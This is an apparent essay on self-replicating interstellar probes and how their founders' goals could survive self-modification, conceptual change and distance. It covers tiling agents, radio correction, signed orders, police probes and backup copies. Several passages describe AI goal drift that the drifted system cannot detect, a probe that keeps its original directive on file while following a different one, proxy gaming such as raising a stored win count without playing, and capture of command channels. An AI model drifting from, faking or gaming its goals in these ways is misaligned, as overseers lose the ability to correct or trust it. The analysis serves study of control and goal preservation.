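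By contrast, Tomasik compares goal preservation to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around at random for long enough may fall in, and then it stays there. But losing the goal can also be permanent. Once a lineage has lost its payload and every record of it, it is a pure replicator, and nothing in a pure replicator would lead it to recover the original purpose. If goals drift for long enough, a lineage may be more likely to become a pure replicator than to end up with its original directive.

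### Small risks over many changes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of self-modifying AI, argues that a system has to prove its changes correct. Without proofs, he writes in a passage that Tomasik quotes, an AI is "guaranteed to go wrong in a billion sequential self-modifications", because every change carries its own independent risk. If that risk is *p*, the chance that the goal survives *n* changes is:

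(1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of changes | p = one in a thousand | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% | 99.9997% | 99.9999997% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 1 million | practically none | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | practically none | practically none | 37% |

If each change carries a risk of one in a billion, 37% of lines would survive a billion changes, so "guaranteed" is too strong. The word is fair if the risk is one in a million, because a line's chance of surviving that many changes would then be about one in 10⁴³⁴.

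For a plan in which every star is at most three generations from home, the figures look reassuring only if a probe's mind changes just once per generation. A probe that settles at a star and redesigns itself every year will make a billion changes in a billion years, even if it never launches another probe.

The risk from each change can also fall over time. Suppose the first change has a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the goal, and each improved mind checks the next change well enough to halve that risk. The total risk then stays below 0.2%, however many changes follow. But the risk can't keep halving forever, because some chance of a hardware fault always remains. A blind spot in the first mind's checking could also pass to all of its successors, making later checks seem more reliable than they are. Making fewer changes is a more dependable way to protect the goal.

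### Trusting a more capable successor

A probe that redesigns itself has to rely on a successor it cannot fully predict, because a successor whose every action it could work out in advance would hardly be worth building. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant observe that an agent's future self is, from its present point of view, just another part of the environment.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on mathematical proofs. They called it the *tiling agents* problem, because the desired property should repeat from one agent to the next like tiles across a floor. Suppose a probe acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. To justify building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule, it might reason that the successor will act only on proofs in T, that whatever T proves is true,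 and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

The difficulty lies in proving that whatever T proves is true. Write □S for "T proves S". The probe needs T to prove □S → S for every statement S of the form "this action is safe". But according to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If T proves □S → S, then T proves S.

If T could prove that all its own safety proofs are correct, it would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

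The probe could instead give its successor a weaker formal system, one that T can prove trustworthy. The successor would then have to give its own successor a still weaker one. If no line of probes will go through more than three redesigns, the designer can start with a system three levels stronger than the last probe needs. Even 1,000 levels would take little space to write down, but a probe designed to improve itself indefinitely would eventually run out of them.

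Later work offers several ways around the obstacle, each with a price:

- *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had themselves found two constructions for an endless sequence of agents whose deductive power never falls below a set level. It also proposes letting the second agent think but not act. For a probe, this could mean a fixed controller that takes all the actions and a separate reasoning program that the probe may improve.
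- A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested that each agent only check that the next contains the same restrictions, and asked whether it would be too severe to stop the line from ever improving its logic. For a probe this seems a mild price, since existing mathematics is more than enough for mining asteroids.
- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and constructs two that do not.

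Agents that reason with probabilities avoid Löb's theorem altogether, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, turned his remark into proofs for agents that use updateless decision theory, which means doing what they would have wanted to commit to before they knew their situation. Write *u* for the agent's utility, *m* for an action that modifies the agent and *a* for an ordinary action. Their main theorem states that, for every *m*:

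E(u | m) ≤ max E(u | a)

Here E is the expected value and the maximum covers all ordinary actions. The agent therefore never expects to do better by modifying itself. The proof relies on the agent knowing that its later self will use the same rule to pick the best action, even if it doesn't know which action that will be. Forcing a particular choice on its later self therefore adds nothing.

Demski and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent knows how good its later choice will be, or overestimates it, which they compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you know the move. They also assume that each modification changes only one response and doesn't force further modifications. This last condition excludes the case that matters most here, a mind that designs another mind that will design a third. Their result also allows the agent to be indifferent to a change, so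 a probe might make one for no particular reason.

Programmers have a more practical method for changes they can specify exactly. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that can rewrite their own interpreter but must supply a proof with every change to a small, trusted checker. In the paper's example, the checker accepts a change that makes "2 3 4" mean 2 × 3 × 4, because "1 + 2" still gives 3, but rejects one that would double every numerical answer. A probe could use such a checker for changes to its navigation software or copying routines. But the checker needs a formal rule, and nobody has one for whether a new planner still gives weight to future people, while a rule that preserved all existing behaviour would also preserve the mistakes in it.

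When proof isn't possible, the probe can test its successor, but tests may reveal little about what the successor will build. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied programs that edit their own code and found a mismatch between how well a program scored on coding tasks and how much it could still improve itself. Goals are harder to test than the abilities they measured, because a successor with altered goals may behave perfectly until it reaches a situation that the test left out.

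### Old goals in new concepts

Learning can disturb a goal even if the probe never changes its own code. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model of the world may contain no atoms as it previously understood them. It must translate the goal into the terms of the new model before it can act on it.

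De Blanc's method looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If *U* gives the value of each old state, the agent values a new state *s* at:

U(φ(s))

The search favours maps that let each model reproduce the other's predictions. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should match the new model's prediction. Both models should also predict the same sensations.

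He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five positions. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

A goal in the middle of the corridor would have been preserved less well. The map splits the new middle position almost evenly between the two inner positions of the old model. If the agent had wanted to stand second from the left, it would now give full value to that position and about half value to the next one along. Translating an inner position into the new model and back recovers it only about 85% of the time. After ten round trips, the agent would be almost as likely to have the wrong inner position (43%) as the right one (47%). A probe should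 therefore keep the original wording of its goal and translate directly from that each time its concepts change, just as it should calibrate its rulers against atoms instead of its parent's ruler.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it becomes unworkable for large models. He also considers defining goals only in terms of what the agent senses, which would survive any change of theory, but rejects this because a sensor reading is only a proxy for what the designer cares about. Omohundro's chess robot shows the danger of pursuing a proxy. If its goal is to maximise a stored count of games won, it can raise the count without playing chess. A probe with a stored count of working telescopes could likewise raise that count without building any.

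A probe might also carry stored human minds that can explain its goal. *AGI and Lock-In*, a summary of a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests preserving entire human minds and asking them about new situations. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* likens this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the American constitution. Stored minds weigh so little that mass would not be an obstacle.

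This is probably a better answer than de Blanc's for words such as "people" or "happy", whose meaning a map between models is unlikely to settle. But the probe has to describe the situation to its advisers, and it can influence their answer by leaving things out. Tomasik doubts that human minds could form sensible opinions about a galaxy full of extremely fast computation. Advisers who studied it long enough to understand it might end up with different values.

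### Frozen minds, protected goals and free learners

A designer has to decide how much of the probe's mind may change. Three designs cover most of the range:

| Design | What stays fixed | What offspring can inherit | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | The whole original mind, restored from an exact archive at each arrival | Nothing learned on the way | Improvements, and any chance to correct the directive |
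| Protected goal store | The directive alone | Knowledge, engines and better planners | Certainty that the rest of the mind still follows the directive |
| Free learner | Nothing | Everything | An intact original to compare itself with |

A frozen probe needs little extra equipment, because an archive of its mind and blueprints weighs at most a few grams and error correction can keep the archive exact. Its main advantage is that drift does not build up from one generation to the next. If each probe has a 1% chance of losing its goal at its own star, a line of probes that learn freely has only about a 0.004% chance of still having the goal after 1,000 generations. With frozen probes, 99% of sites keep the goal, however far they are from home.

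That calculation assumes that a parent whose goals have changed still launches copies of the original. Omohundro's argument implies that it would rather launch copies with its new goals. The designer should therefore have each probe build and launch its successors early, before it has learned or redesigned much. This fits the high fan-out plan well, because each probe in that plan launches nearly all its successors at once. Afterwards, the probe can restore itself from the archive at regular intervals. It would want to keep its notes on the local mines and orbits, but if its goals had drifted when it wrote them, the notes could mislead the restored probe.

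Relearning the same lessons would add little time. If each of Barlow's probes needed 50 years to rediscover how to mine an asteroid, crossing the galaxy would take about half a per cent longer. Missing a major invention would cause a longer delay. An engine twice as fast would cut Barlow's generation time from 11,000 years to 6,000, but frozen probes would keep using the old one. They would also repeat any error in the directive at every star, and a predator that had learned to deceive one could deceive them all. Freezing therefore suits launchers who have waited until their technology has nearly stopped improving and who are confident about what they want.

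A probe with a protected goal store can still benefit from learning. Hanson, as Tomasik reports, thinks it may be possible to keep an AI's values in small, modular parts, stored in several copies and insulated from changes elsewhere. But other parts of the mind have to read the stored goals, interpret them and turn them into plans, and those parts keep changing. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, suggested an intermediate approach in which the learning method never changes but is general enough for what it learns to become very powerful. This would remove the risk from redesigning the learner, though the probe could still reinterpret its goal as its concepts changed.

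The free learner is the most adaptable design and the hardest to check. It could correct a foolish directive, which neither of the other designs can do alone, but it could just as easily discard a wise one. A launcher who trusted reflection more than any particular goal might still choose it.

For most purposes, it seems best to combine inheritance from parent probes with an archive. Probes could pass on maps, ore chemistry and engine designs, which their offspring can check against the physical world, while each new probe would get its values and judgement from the archive. The offspring would have to treat inherited knowledge as claims to test, since a parent could pass on a true report about engines along with a false one about who counts as a person.

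### Lock-in and competition

*Lock-in* is a state in which goals or institutions are fixed for a very long time. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all the work humans do, would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. They think such AI could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values, and could run institutions that would, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

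The reasons apply well to probes. Assadi points out that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and that writing loses some of what the writer meant. Digital minds need not die, and whole minds can be stored in place of written instructions. Besides storage, Finnveden and colleagues discuss why an AI's goals might drift, how institutions would interpret the goals, and how they could verify that new systems were loyal.

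Their claim is about what would be possible, and it is easier to accept for a civilisation on one planet than for a scattered one, because overseers who share a planet can inspect one another every day, while probes at different stars have to maintain themselves for years without outside help. Tomasik thinks constant surveillance and editing rebellious minds might make conformity more durable than it was in past dictatorships, but he still leans towards thinking that goals are hard to preserve for long. He also expects them to drift a great deal before anyone manages it. If so, the probes would faithfully preserve values that people today might find almost completely alien.

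Hanson grants that AIs with protected values may drift much less than humans do, but he expects their values to shift anyway through competition and changes in influence. This can happen without any individual mind changing, because a lineage that builds telescopes can keep its goal perfectly and still lose ground to one whose only goal is territory.

Christiano argues that owners of capital could keep their share of influence, at least on average, because machines would faithfully carry out their wishes and most new wealth would come from investment. Tomasik replies that luck would still make some owners richer than others, and that losses would not be random because coalitions form against particular groups. Neighbouring probes might likewise unite against a lineage whose directive they find threatening, and that directive could disappear from most of the galaxy even if every archive preserved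 it.

However, competition can select only among probes that differ. If every probe in the reachable universe comes from one archive, there will be no differences to select until some site drifts or a rival arrives. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest where several groups launch at about the same time, or where minds redesign themselves freely. Assadi describes how far such redesign might go. Digital minds that compete for work could evolve to concentrate better, enjoy work more or fear failure more. In an extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom, they might lose consciousness because it brought no economic advantage. A probe that had changed in this way might still store the original directive, even though it no longer meant anything to anyone on board.

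## Correcting and policing probes from outside

A probe whose goals have drifted may not detect the change, because it judges itself by the altered goals. Its founders or probes at neighbouring stars might detect it, but they would then need some way to correct the probe.

Shulman's least demanding directive requires a probe only to obey orders that travel behind the frontier, which leaves the founders in charge. They can launch early, keep thinking about what they want, and radio their conclusions to the probe. How well this works depends on how far away the probe is.

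### Orders by radio

Suppose a probe leaves at 0.8c for a star 20,000 light years away and arrives after 25,000 years. The founders find a mistake in its directive 1,000 years after launch and transmit a correction. The signal overtakes the probe 4,000 light years from home, and the probe can receive it if it listens during the flight. If it listens only after landing, the signal passes the star 4,000 years before the probe arrives, so the founders have to keep repeating it.

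A correction gets to the destination before the probe if it leaves home within this time after the launch:

L (1/v − 1/c)

Here *L* is the distance and *v* the probe's speed. The limit is 5,000 years in this example, but only about 200 years for a probe at 0.99c, so faster probes leave less time to decide on a correction.

Later corrections reach the probe after it has started work. If the founders notice the mistake 10,000 years after launch, the probe will have followed the wrong directive for 5,000 years before it hears from them. If it asks them a question, it waits 40,000 years for the answer. *AGI and Lock-In* favours having one central source interpret a complicated goal, partly because a system can then ask for clarification in unfamiliar cases, as far as communication delays allow. A probe this far away needs a rule to follow while it waits, such as postponing any action it cannot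 undo.

Some answers sent to probes beyond our galaxy would never arrive. Ord calculates that a signal sent today can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years, which is less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. Most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already past that limit, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). In terms of galaxies' present distances, the limit shrinks by about half every 12 billion years.

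Take a galaxy that is now 10 billion light years away. In the cosmological model that Ord uses, a probe launched at 0.99c gets there in about 17 billion years. What happens to a correction depends on when it leaves home:

| Time of sending, after launch | Time of arrival |
|---|---|
| Up to 300 million years | Before the probe |
| 5 billion years | About 17 billion years after the probe |
| More than 8.5 billion years | Never |

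The founders' last chance to send an order that can reach this galaxy therefore comes about eight billion years before the probe lands. They will never learn whether it landed, because its report would be sent too late to reach them.

An order that responds to a probe's report requires three journeys: the probe's flight out, its report back and the order itself. Even if the probe travels at almost the speed of light, all three fit within the limit of 16.5 billion light years only if the destination galaxy is within 5.5 billion light years. In the other 26/27 of the reachable volume, founders can send orders but cannot base them on anything the probe found there.

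Contact can last much longer within the Local Group, because gravity holds the Milky Way and the group's 54 other members together. Orders could still travel among them after the expansion of space has cut the group off from all the others. Ord warns that these limits assume the expansion keeps accelerating, and may not hold if a substantially different model replaces the current one.

### Forged, conflicting and missing orders

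A probe that obeys radio messages needs a way to check who sent them. The usual method is a digital signature. The founders keep a secret number, the private key, and store a matching public key in every probe. They use the private key to sign each order, and the probe uses the public key to check the signature. Working out the private key from the public one should be too hard for anyone to do.

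A method for signing orders that should be secure may not stay secure for a billion years. Anyone who breaks it can forge orders to every probe that relies on it. The founders could send a better method, signed with the old one, but it would travel no faster than the forgeries, so an attacker closer to the probe would reach it first.

An order with a genuine signature can still mislead a probe. An attacker could record an old order and send it again, so the founders should number their orders and tell probes to ignore any order whose number isn't higher than the last one they accepted. The founders might also split into factions that each hold the key. If probes obey the order with the highest number, each faction has a reason to pick an enormous one. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests having several sources of interpretation that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result. For civilisations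 that have been apart for a long time, it suggests settling differences when they meet by a procedure that was fixed in advance and perfectly preserved.

A probe may also stop receiving messages because its founders have died out, their transmitter has failed, or somebody is jamming the signal. Cosmic expansion causes a more gradual silence by stretching the gaps between messages. In the example above, orders sent once a year, five billion years after launch, would arrive about five and a half years apart, and the gaps would keep growing. If messages from a nearby star stop abruptly, the cause is something other than expansion.

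An attacker who jams a probe's communications can trigger whatever it is designed to do when messages stop, whether that is following its own judgement or shutting down. A reasonable compromise is for the probe to stop launching new probes, guard the local resources, and wait a long time before adopting a purpose that the founders stored on board. For a probe in a distant galaxy, the designer can calculate when the last order could arrive and set the wait to end then. Without such a date, the probe might guard its resources until they were no longer useful to anyone.

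### Neighbours and police

Neighbouring probes can respond much sooner than the founders. Probes 10 light years apart can exchange a question and an answer in 20 years. Each probe could regularly ask the others for a checksum of their directive, calculated with a new random number each time so that a probe can't reuse an old answer. If an answer was wrong, the probe that asked could send a clean copy of the directive.

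Checking the stored directive would catch accidental damage, but not a probe that keeps the original directive on file and follows a different one. Rosenthal (2010), writing about digital archives, doubts even that a few backups and an occasional checksum will keep data safe. Somebody has to be there to observe what a probe is actually doing.

Armstrong and Sandberg think that the police probes meant to stop fugitives could also stay in place unobtrusively "to prevent unauthorized changes". They expect an expansion with few generations of probes to be easier to control centrally. Headquarters could not supervise probes across interstellar distances, so central control has to come mostly from the programming that all the probes share.

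Police also have to arrive before fugitives settle somewhere the police can't reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the number of galaxies that probes travelling at 0.99c can reach falls by a little under one a year. If police left a year after fugitives of the same speed, only about one galaxy would be within the fugitives' reach but not theirs, and the fugitives would have to know which one it was. Fugitives that flew faster than the police would have many more to choose from.

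The systems that police probes can go wrong too. One that studies a suspect probe's reasoning closely might come to agree with it. *AGI and Lock-In* proposes regular resets to a tested state, and supervisors that check what a system does without taking in everything it has learned. If new information corrupts some of the testers, others can raise the alarm and have them reset as well. This is a good defence against policing systems that change while in service, but not against a fault that was in the archive from the start.

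Suppose the police design has a flaw that makes it treat any new scientific knowledge as an unauthorised change. If every galaxy uses that design, the police will stop probes everywhere from learning. Using different designs would spread the risk. If each of the 4.13 billion galaxies within reach at 0.99c had its own design, and each design had a one in a million chance of being faulty, about 4,000 galaxies would have faulty police. With one shared design, there would be a one in a million chance that every galaxy had faulty police.

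The expected loss is the same with one design or several, so the better choice depends on whether a failure can spread. If one failure could ruin everything, a single well-tested design is safer, because at least one of several designs would almost certainly fail. Once expansion has isolated the galaxies from one another, a failure can't spread between them, and using different designs prevents a total loss.

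At a single site, three police probes of different designs could take a majority vote before they act. If their errors are independent, and each has a 1% chance of missing a corrupted machine and a 1% chance of condemning a healthy one, the vote reduces both chances to about 0.03%.

### How many copies last forever

Armstrong and Sandberg say that police probes could remain in place indefinitely with the right backup strategy, which they had worked out the year before. Keeping a fixed number of copies is not enough, because eventually all of them will be lost in the same period. If each copy has a 10% chance of being lost in a given period, three independent copies have a one in 1,000 chance of all being lost in that period. Even if the survivors replace every lost copy between periods, the chance of the set lasting 10,000 periods is less than one in 20,000.

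The solution is to add copies over time, and Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that very few are enough. Write *µ* for the chance of losing one copy in a period and *N(t)* for the number of copies in period *t*. If losses are independent, the chance of losing all the copies in that period is *µ* raised to the power *N(t)*. The chance of surviving forever is the product, over all periods, of:

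1 − µ^N(t)

This product stays above zero if the chances of total loss shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. With *µ* at 10%, let the number of copies be 2 log₁₀ *t*, rounded up, and start the clock at *t* = 10, when there are two. Ignoring the rounding, which only helps, the chance of total loss in period *t* is:

0.1^(2 log₁₀ t) = 1/t²

The chance of surviving from period 10 to period *T* is then:

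(1 − 1/10²)(1 − 1/11²) … (1 − 1/T²) = (9/10) × (T + 1)/T

As *T* grows, this approaches 90%. The lineage needs six copies in period 1,000, 18 in period one billion and 24 in period one trillion. Apart from these rare additions, it only has to replace its losses.

Half as many copies would not be enough. With log₁₀ *t* copies, the chance of total loss in each period is 1/*t*, and the chance of lasting until period *T* is 9/*T*, which approaches zero as *T* grows. In general, Sandberg and Armstrong find that log*ₐ* *t* copies are enough if 1 < *a* < 1/*µ*.

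*Survival Strategies* (2008) had already pointed out that the number of copies need not grow exponentially. It also describes a way to survive without adding any, by making each year safer than the last. If the yearly chance of survival starts at *p*, and each year's chance is the previous year's raised to the power 0.6, the chance of surviving forever equals the chance of surviving two and a half years at the original risk. With *p* at 90%, that is 77%. A probe would have to keep improving its defences forever, which seems harder than building an occasional copy.

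Extra copies give less protection when the risks to them are not independent. Copies around the same unstable star can all be destroyed together, and a large collection may attract attackers. Sandberg and Armstrong show that moderate correlation does little harm. If half the copies always share the same fate, 46 copies are as safe as 24 independent ones. But making more copies does not protect against a risk to all of them that never shrinks. If some event has a one in a billion chance per period of destroying every copy, the lineage will probably be gone within a billion periods.

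Such shared risks, including a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies, probably matter most in practice. Sandberg and Armstrong would run several of these systems independently and slowly add more, with a further system to replace the ones that fail. They concede that the expansion of the universe will eventually put fresh material out of reach, and that matter may not stay stable enough to store anything. After galaxy groups lose contact, each group must keep enough copies for itself, since it cannot get replacements from outside.

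Most importantly, the result is about whether the founders' directive survives, which requires only that one copy exists somewhere. The directive could survive in 24 perfect archives while 100 billion probes did something else, because control requires the machines at a site to obey it. Extra copies can also weaken control. If each of 24 copies has the authority to issue orders and an independent 1% chance of corruption, there is a 21% chance that at least one copy with that authority is corrupted.

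### Correction and capture

The channel that lets founders correct a mistake also gives others a way to take over the probes. The founders could require several keys for each order. A thief who stole enough keys could still take control, and founders who lost too many could no longer correct the probes.

| Keys needed for an order | Chance of capture | Chance that founders lose their say |
|---|---|---|
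| 1 of 7 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

A middle setting is much safer than either extreme, provided the thefts are independent. An invader who conquered the founders' planet might take all seven keys at once. Keeping the keys at different stars would prevent this but delay each order by years. *AGI and Lock-In* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could defend itself, because a single hack might do far more damage where power is centralised.

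Holding the keys also doesn't guarantee that someone shares the founders' goals. The founders' descendants may come to want something the founders would have hated, and they could still sign valid commands to the probes.

Designers could limit what someone who seizes the command channel can do. Probes might accept orders to stop or wait but not to start anything new, so a thief could leave a galaxy's resources unused but not turn them into weapons. Or orders might take effect only after 100,000 years, long enough for anyone in the Milky Way to object. Both limits would also restrict the founders, who could halt a bad project but not replace it under the first, and would have to let it continue for 100,000 years under the second.

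One participant in an online discussion of intergalactic travel argued for launching anyway. If the ancient Greeks could have sent a self-replicating probe to a galaxy that was about to pass out of reach, he would rather they had done so, and filled the galaxy with ancient Greek morality, than lost the chance to reach it. He suggested improving the probe by having it accept messages from home that admitted a mistake and gave a convincing moral argument for the correction. The only remaining worry would then be irreversible acts before the message arrived. Others thought that worry was serious, since the probes might destroy young alien civilisations or prevent new ones from arising.

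Radio signals can reach galaxies that a probe travelling at 0.99c cannot, so corrections sent during the next two billion years would still reach probes at the edge of their range. If the ancient Greeks had launched such probes, their descendants would have had time to reject slavery and send corrections.

Sending arguments instead of orders also makes a stolen key less useful, because the probe would obey only if the argument persuaded it. But the probe would have to tell a good moral argument from a clever bad one, and it would judge them by the same Greek values that needed correcting. If the probe instead obeyed any order sent with the key, control would depend on who held the key. Over 2,500 years, the key could have passed to Macedonian kings, Roman emperors and anyone who captured the city where it was kept, and any of them could have sent an order before a better one arrived.

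The choice is also usually less urgent than the example suggests. Waiting from the time of the ancient Greeks until today would have put only about 2,000 of more than four billion galaxies out of reach of a 0.99c probe. Another participant would have spent a million years thinking before launching, which would put fewer than one galaxy in 5,000 out of reach. Unless a rival is about to launch, founders who doubt their own values have time to correct them at home, where no probe has to decide whether the correction is genuine.

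## What goal preservation does to the value of an expansion

Keeping the founders' goals intact for billions of years is worth the trouble only if those goals are better than whatever would replace them. A simple model keeps the parts of that question separate. Let *R* be the resources an expansion ends up holding and *s* the share it uses up on spreading. The settlers put the rest to some purpose. With probability *p*, a site still has the founders' goals, and each unit of resources there produces a value *g*. Otherwise the goals have drifted, and each unit produces *d* on average. The expected value of the expansion is then:

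V = R(1 − s)[pg + (1 − p)d]

The values *g* and *d* have to come from an impartial observer, because the founders, judging by their own standard, would nearly always rank their goals above the alternatives, even if those goals were terrible.

### Four expansions

In this example, *R* is 100 for the whole reachable universe. A unit of resources is worth 1 if it supports flourishing lives, 0 if it supports nothing that can feel, and −1 if it supports lives as bad as the flourishing ones are good. Pure replicators use all their resources to spread, while probes with a payload use a tenth of theirs. Sites that drift produce nothing of value (*d* = 0), as they would if they decayed into pure replicators.

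| Expansion | Share spent on spreading (s) | Chance of preservation (p) | Value under the original goals (g) | Total value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure replicators | 100% | Any | 0 | 0 |
| Good payload, preserved | 10% | 99% | 1 | 89.1 |
| Good payload that drifts | 10% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| Bad payload, preserved | 10% | 99% | −1 | −89.1 |

One example of a bad payload comes from a hypothetical offer to a potential backer in Olson's *Capturing the cosmos*. The probes would carry the information to rebuild human bodies and minds on every world, and a copy of the backer, with all his memories, would rule countless worlds absolutely. If the backer is cruel, his subjects' best hope is that the directive decays. With a 10% chance of preservation, the bad payload would be worth −9 instead of −89.1. Better preservation therefore makes the good payload about ten times better and the bad one about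 ten times worse.

If founders are unsure of their own values, there might be a 60% chance that their probes carry the good payload and a 40% chance that they carry the bad one. The expansion is then worth 17.8 on average if its goals are preserved and 1.8 if they drift, but preserving them also brings a 40% chance of filling the reachable universe with misery.

In the model, preserving goals can also improve an expansion that should not be launched at all. Preservation helps whenever *g* is greater than *d*, even if both are negative. For example, if the founders' goals would produce −0.5 per unit and drifted goals −1, preservation would nearly halve the harm, but not launching would avoid it entirely.

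### The size of the stakes

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known argument for treating *R* as enormous. It argues that advanced technology could sustain a vast number of happy people in the accessible part of the universe, so every year of delay prevents lives worth living. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković calls Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ lives conservative and thinks 10⁴⁶ more likely. This 100-million-fold difference does not affect the choice between payloads, because *R* multiplies the good and bad cases equally.

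In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that utilitarians should maximise safety, meaning the probability that colonisation eventually occurs, rather than hurry. That definition is too narrow here, since pure replicators could occupy every galaxy and produce nothing of value. A wiki entry with the same title distinguishes the value lost when expansion is delayed from the value lost when it fails or is flawed, and goal drift is one such flaw.

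Flaws can easily matter more than delay. Waiting a million years would put fewer than one galaxy in 5,000 out of reach, which reduces *R* by less than 0.02%. If the founders used the time to raise *p* from 99% to 99.1%, they would gain about 0.1%, at least five times the loss. They would also lose a million years of happy lives, but that is a small fraction of the total if the settled galaxies last for trillions of years. The calculation assumes that no rival launches in the meantime.

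The model also fits Shulman's estimate that an even split with the Locusts, with nothing wasted, could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly. Halving *R* halves *V*, from 89.1 to 44.6, provided the Eudaimonians' goals survive. If those goals had only a 10% chance of surviving, the split would be worth 4.5.

His estimate also assumes the Locusts' half is worth nothing. He allows that they might produce negative welfare. If each unit they held were worth −0.2, the split would be worth 34.6.

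### Suffering in the payload

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011, last updated 2019), Tomasik gives a probability of about 70% that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevented. The estimate leaves out happiness and any other benefits.

He expects most of the suffering to be a by-product of other aims. Settlers might spread wild animals to new planets, where most of the young would die in pain soon after birth. Scientists might simulate evolution on thousands of kinds of planet, and military planners might simulate battles, in enough detail that the simulated creatures would feel pain. Useful learning algorithms might resemble the pain systems in animal brains closely enough to suffer, and an efficient civilisation might run them everywhere.

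Settlers might also relieve suffering on other planets, but Tomasik doubts that this could make up for the suffering they would add. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A civilisation that captured all of its star's light and used it for computation could support so many minds that even a very low rate of suffering would add up to more than a whole biosphere contains.

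Tomasik also gives a reason to doubt that drifted goals are harmless. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still do science, perhaps by experimenting on creatures that can feel, and it might need sentient robots to run its factories. If *d* is −0.2 instead of 0, a good payload that drifts is worth −7.2, so its founders would have done better not to launch it.

He works through one case in which compassionate settlers might still do good, by occupying territory that crueller aliens would otherwise take. Suppose humans would cause half as much suffering there as the aliens. Human settlement then reduces suffering if the chance of aliens coming is above 50%. But the human settlers might lose their compassion, through evolution or a takeover by AI, and become as bad as the aliens. If the chance of that is *Q*, the chance of aliens has to be greater than:

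Q + 0.5(1 − Q) = (1 + Q)/2

Tomasik tries a *Q* of 50% and suspects that it is too low. The chance of aliens would then have to be above 75%, which he finds hard to defend. If *Q* were 10%, a chance above 55% would be enough. Preserving compassion therefore greatly strengthens the case for settlement, even if we assume that settlement is bad in itself.

Tomasik recommends a compromise rather than trying to stop space settlement, because he expects somebody to settle space whatever its opponents do. People worried about suffering would let the others expand in exchange for safeguards, such as a ban on simulations that suffer. This compromise depends heavily on goal preservation, because the opponents would give up their resistance before the launch, while the settlers would have to keep their side of the bargain for billions of years afterwards.

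### Suffering in the probes

The model assigns no value to resources used for spreading. A critic commenting on Shulman's argument asked whether their value might be negative, because the probes might suffer. If every probe that ran out of energy felt something like starvation, and defence consumed most of what the survivors captured, the suffering caused by spreading could outweigh the happiness at the end.

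Shulman answered by considering where computation takes place. A probe consists largely of engines, fuel and shielding, which do no computing. In the 30-gram fusion probe, for example, the replicator is only about two millionths of the launch mass. Solar panels, antimatter factories and weapons don't contain much computation either. The critic replied that the programs managing the factories probably would contain a lot, and that good control programs may need error signals like those pain provides. Shulman had allowed for this. He thought that even if the control programs felt as bad as possible, they would have far fewer resources than the payload and would run at higher temperatures, where each calculation takes more energy. The critic largely accepted this and admitted to probably having been too pessimistic.

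The answer is convincing for a payload that succeeds. If control programs did a millionth of all the computation, their suffering would have to be about a million times as intense as the payload's happiness to cancel it. But pure replicators have no happy payload to offset their suffering, and neither does a lineage that has lost its payload through drift. If their control programs can feel, the value of the first expansion in the table is the value of what they feel, multiplied by all the resources they use.

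### Whether to fix goals at all

The case for preserving goals is that what people now value could easily disappear. Tomasik imagines a small mammal of 50 million years ago that finds its ancestors' tails have been getting longer and predicts that tails will keep growing forever. He thinks people make the same mistake when they see a few centuries of growing compassion and expect a compassionate far future. Compassion may be a passing phase unless there is some way to preserve it.

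The case against preserving goals also draws on history. Tomasik notes that medieval European peasants might be horrified by today's irreligion and equality between the sexes. If they had been able to launch probes with a permanent directive, those probes might still be enforcing their views across the galaxy. One commenter on Shulman's argument found it bizarre to dictate values to beings billions of years in the future, and thought our descendants would be much better placed to know what they want.

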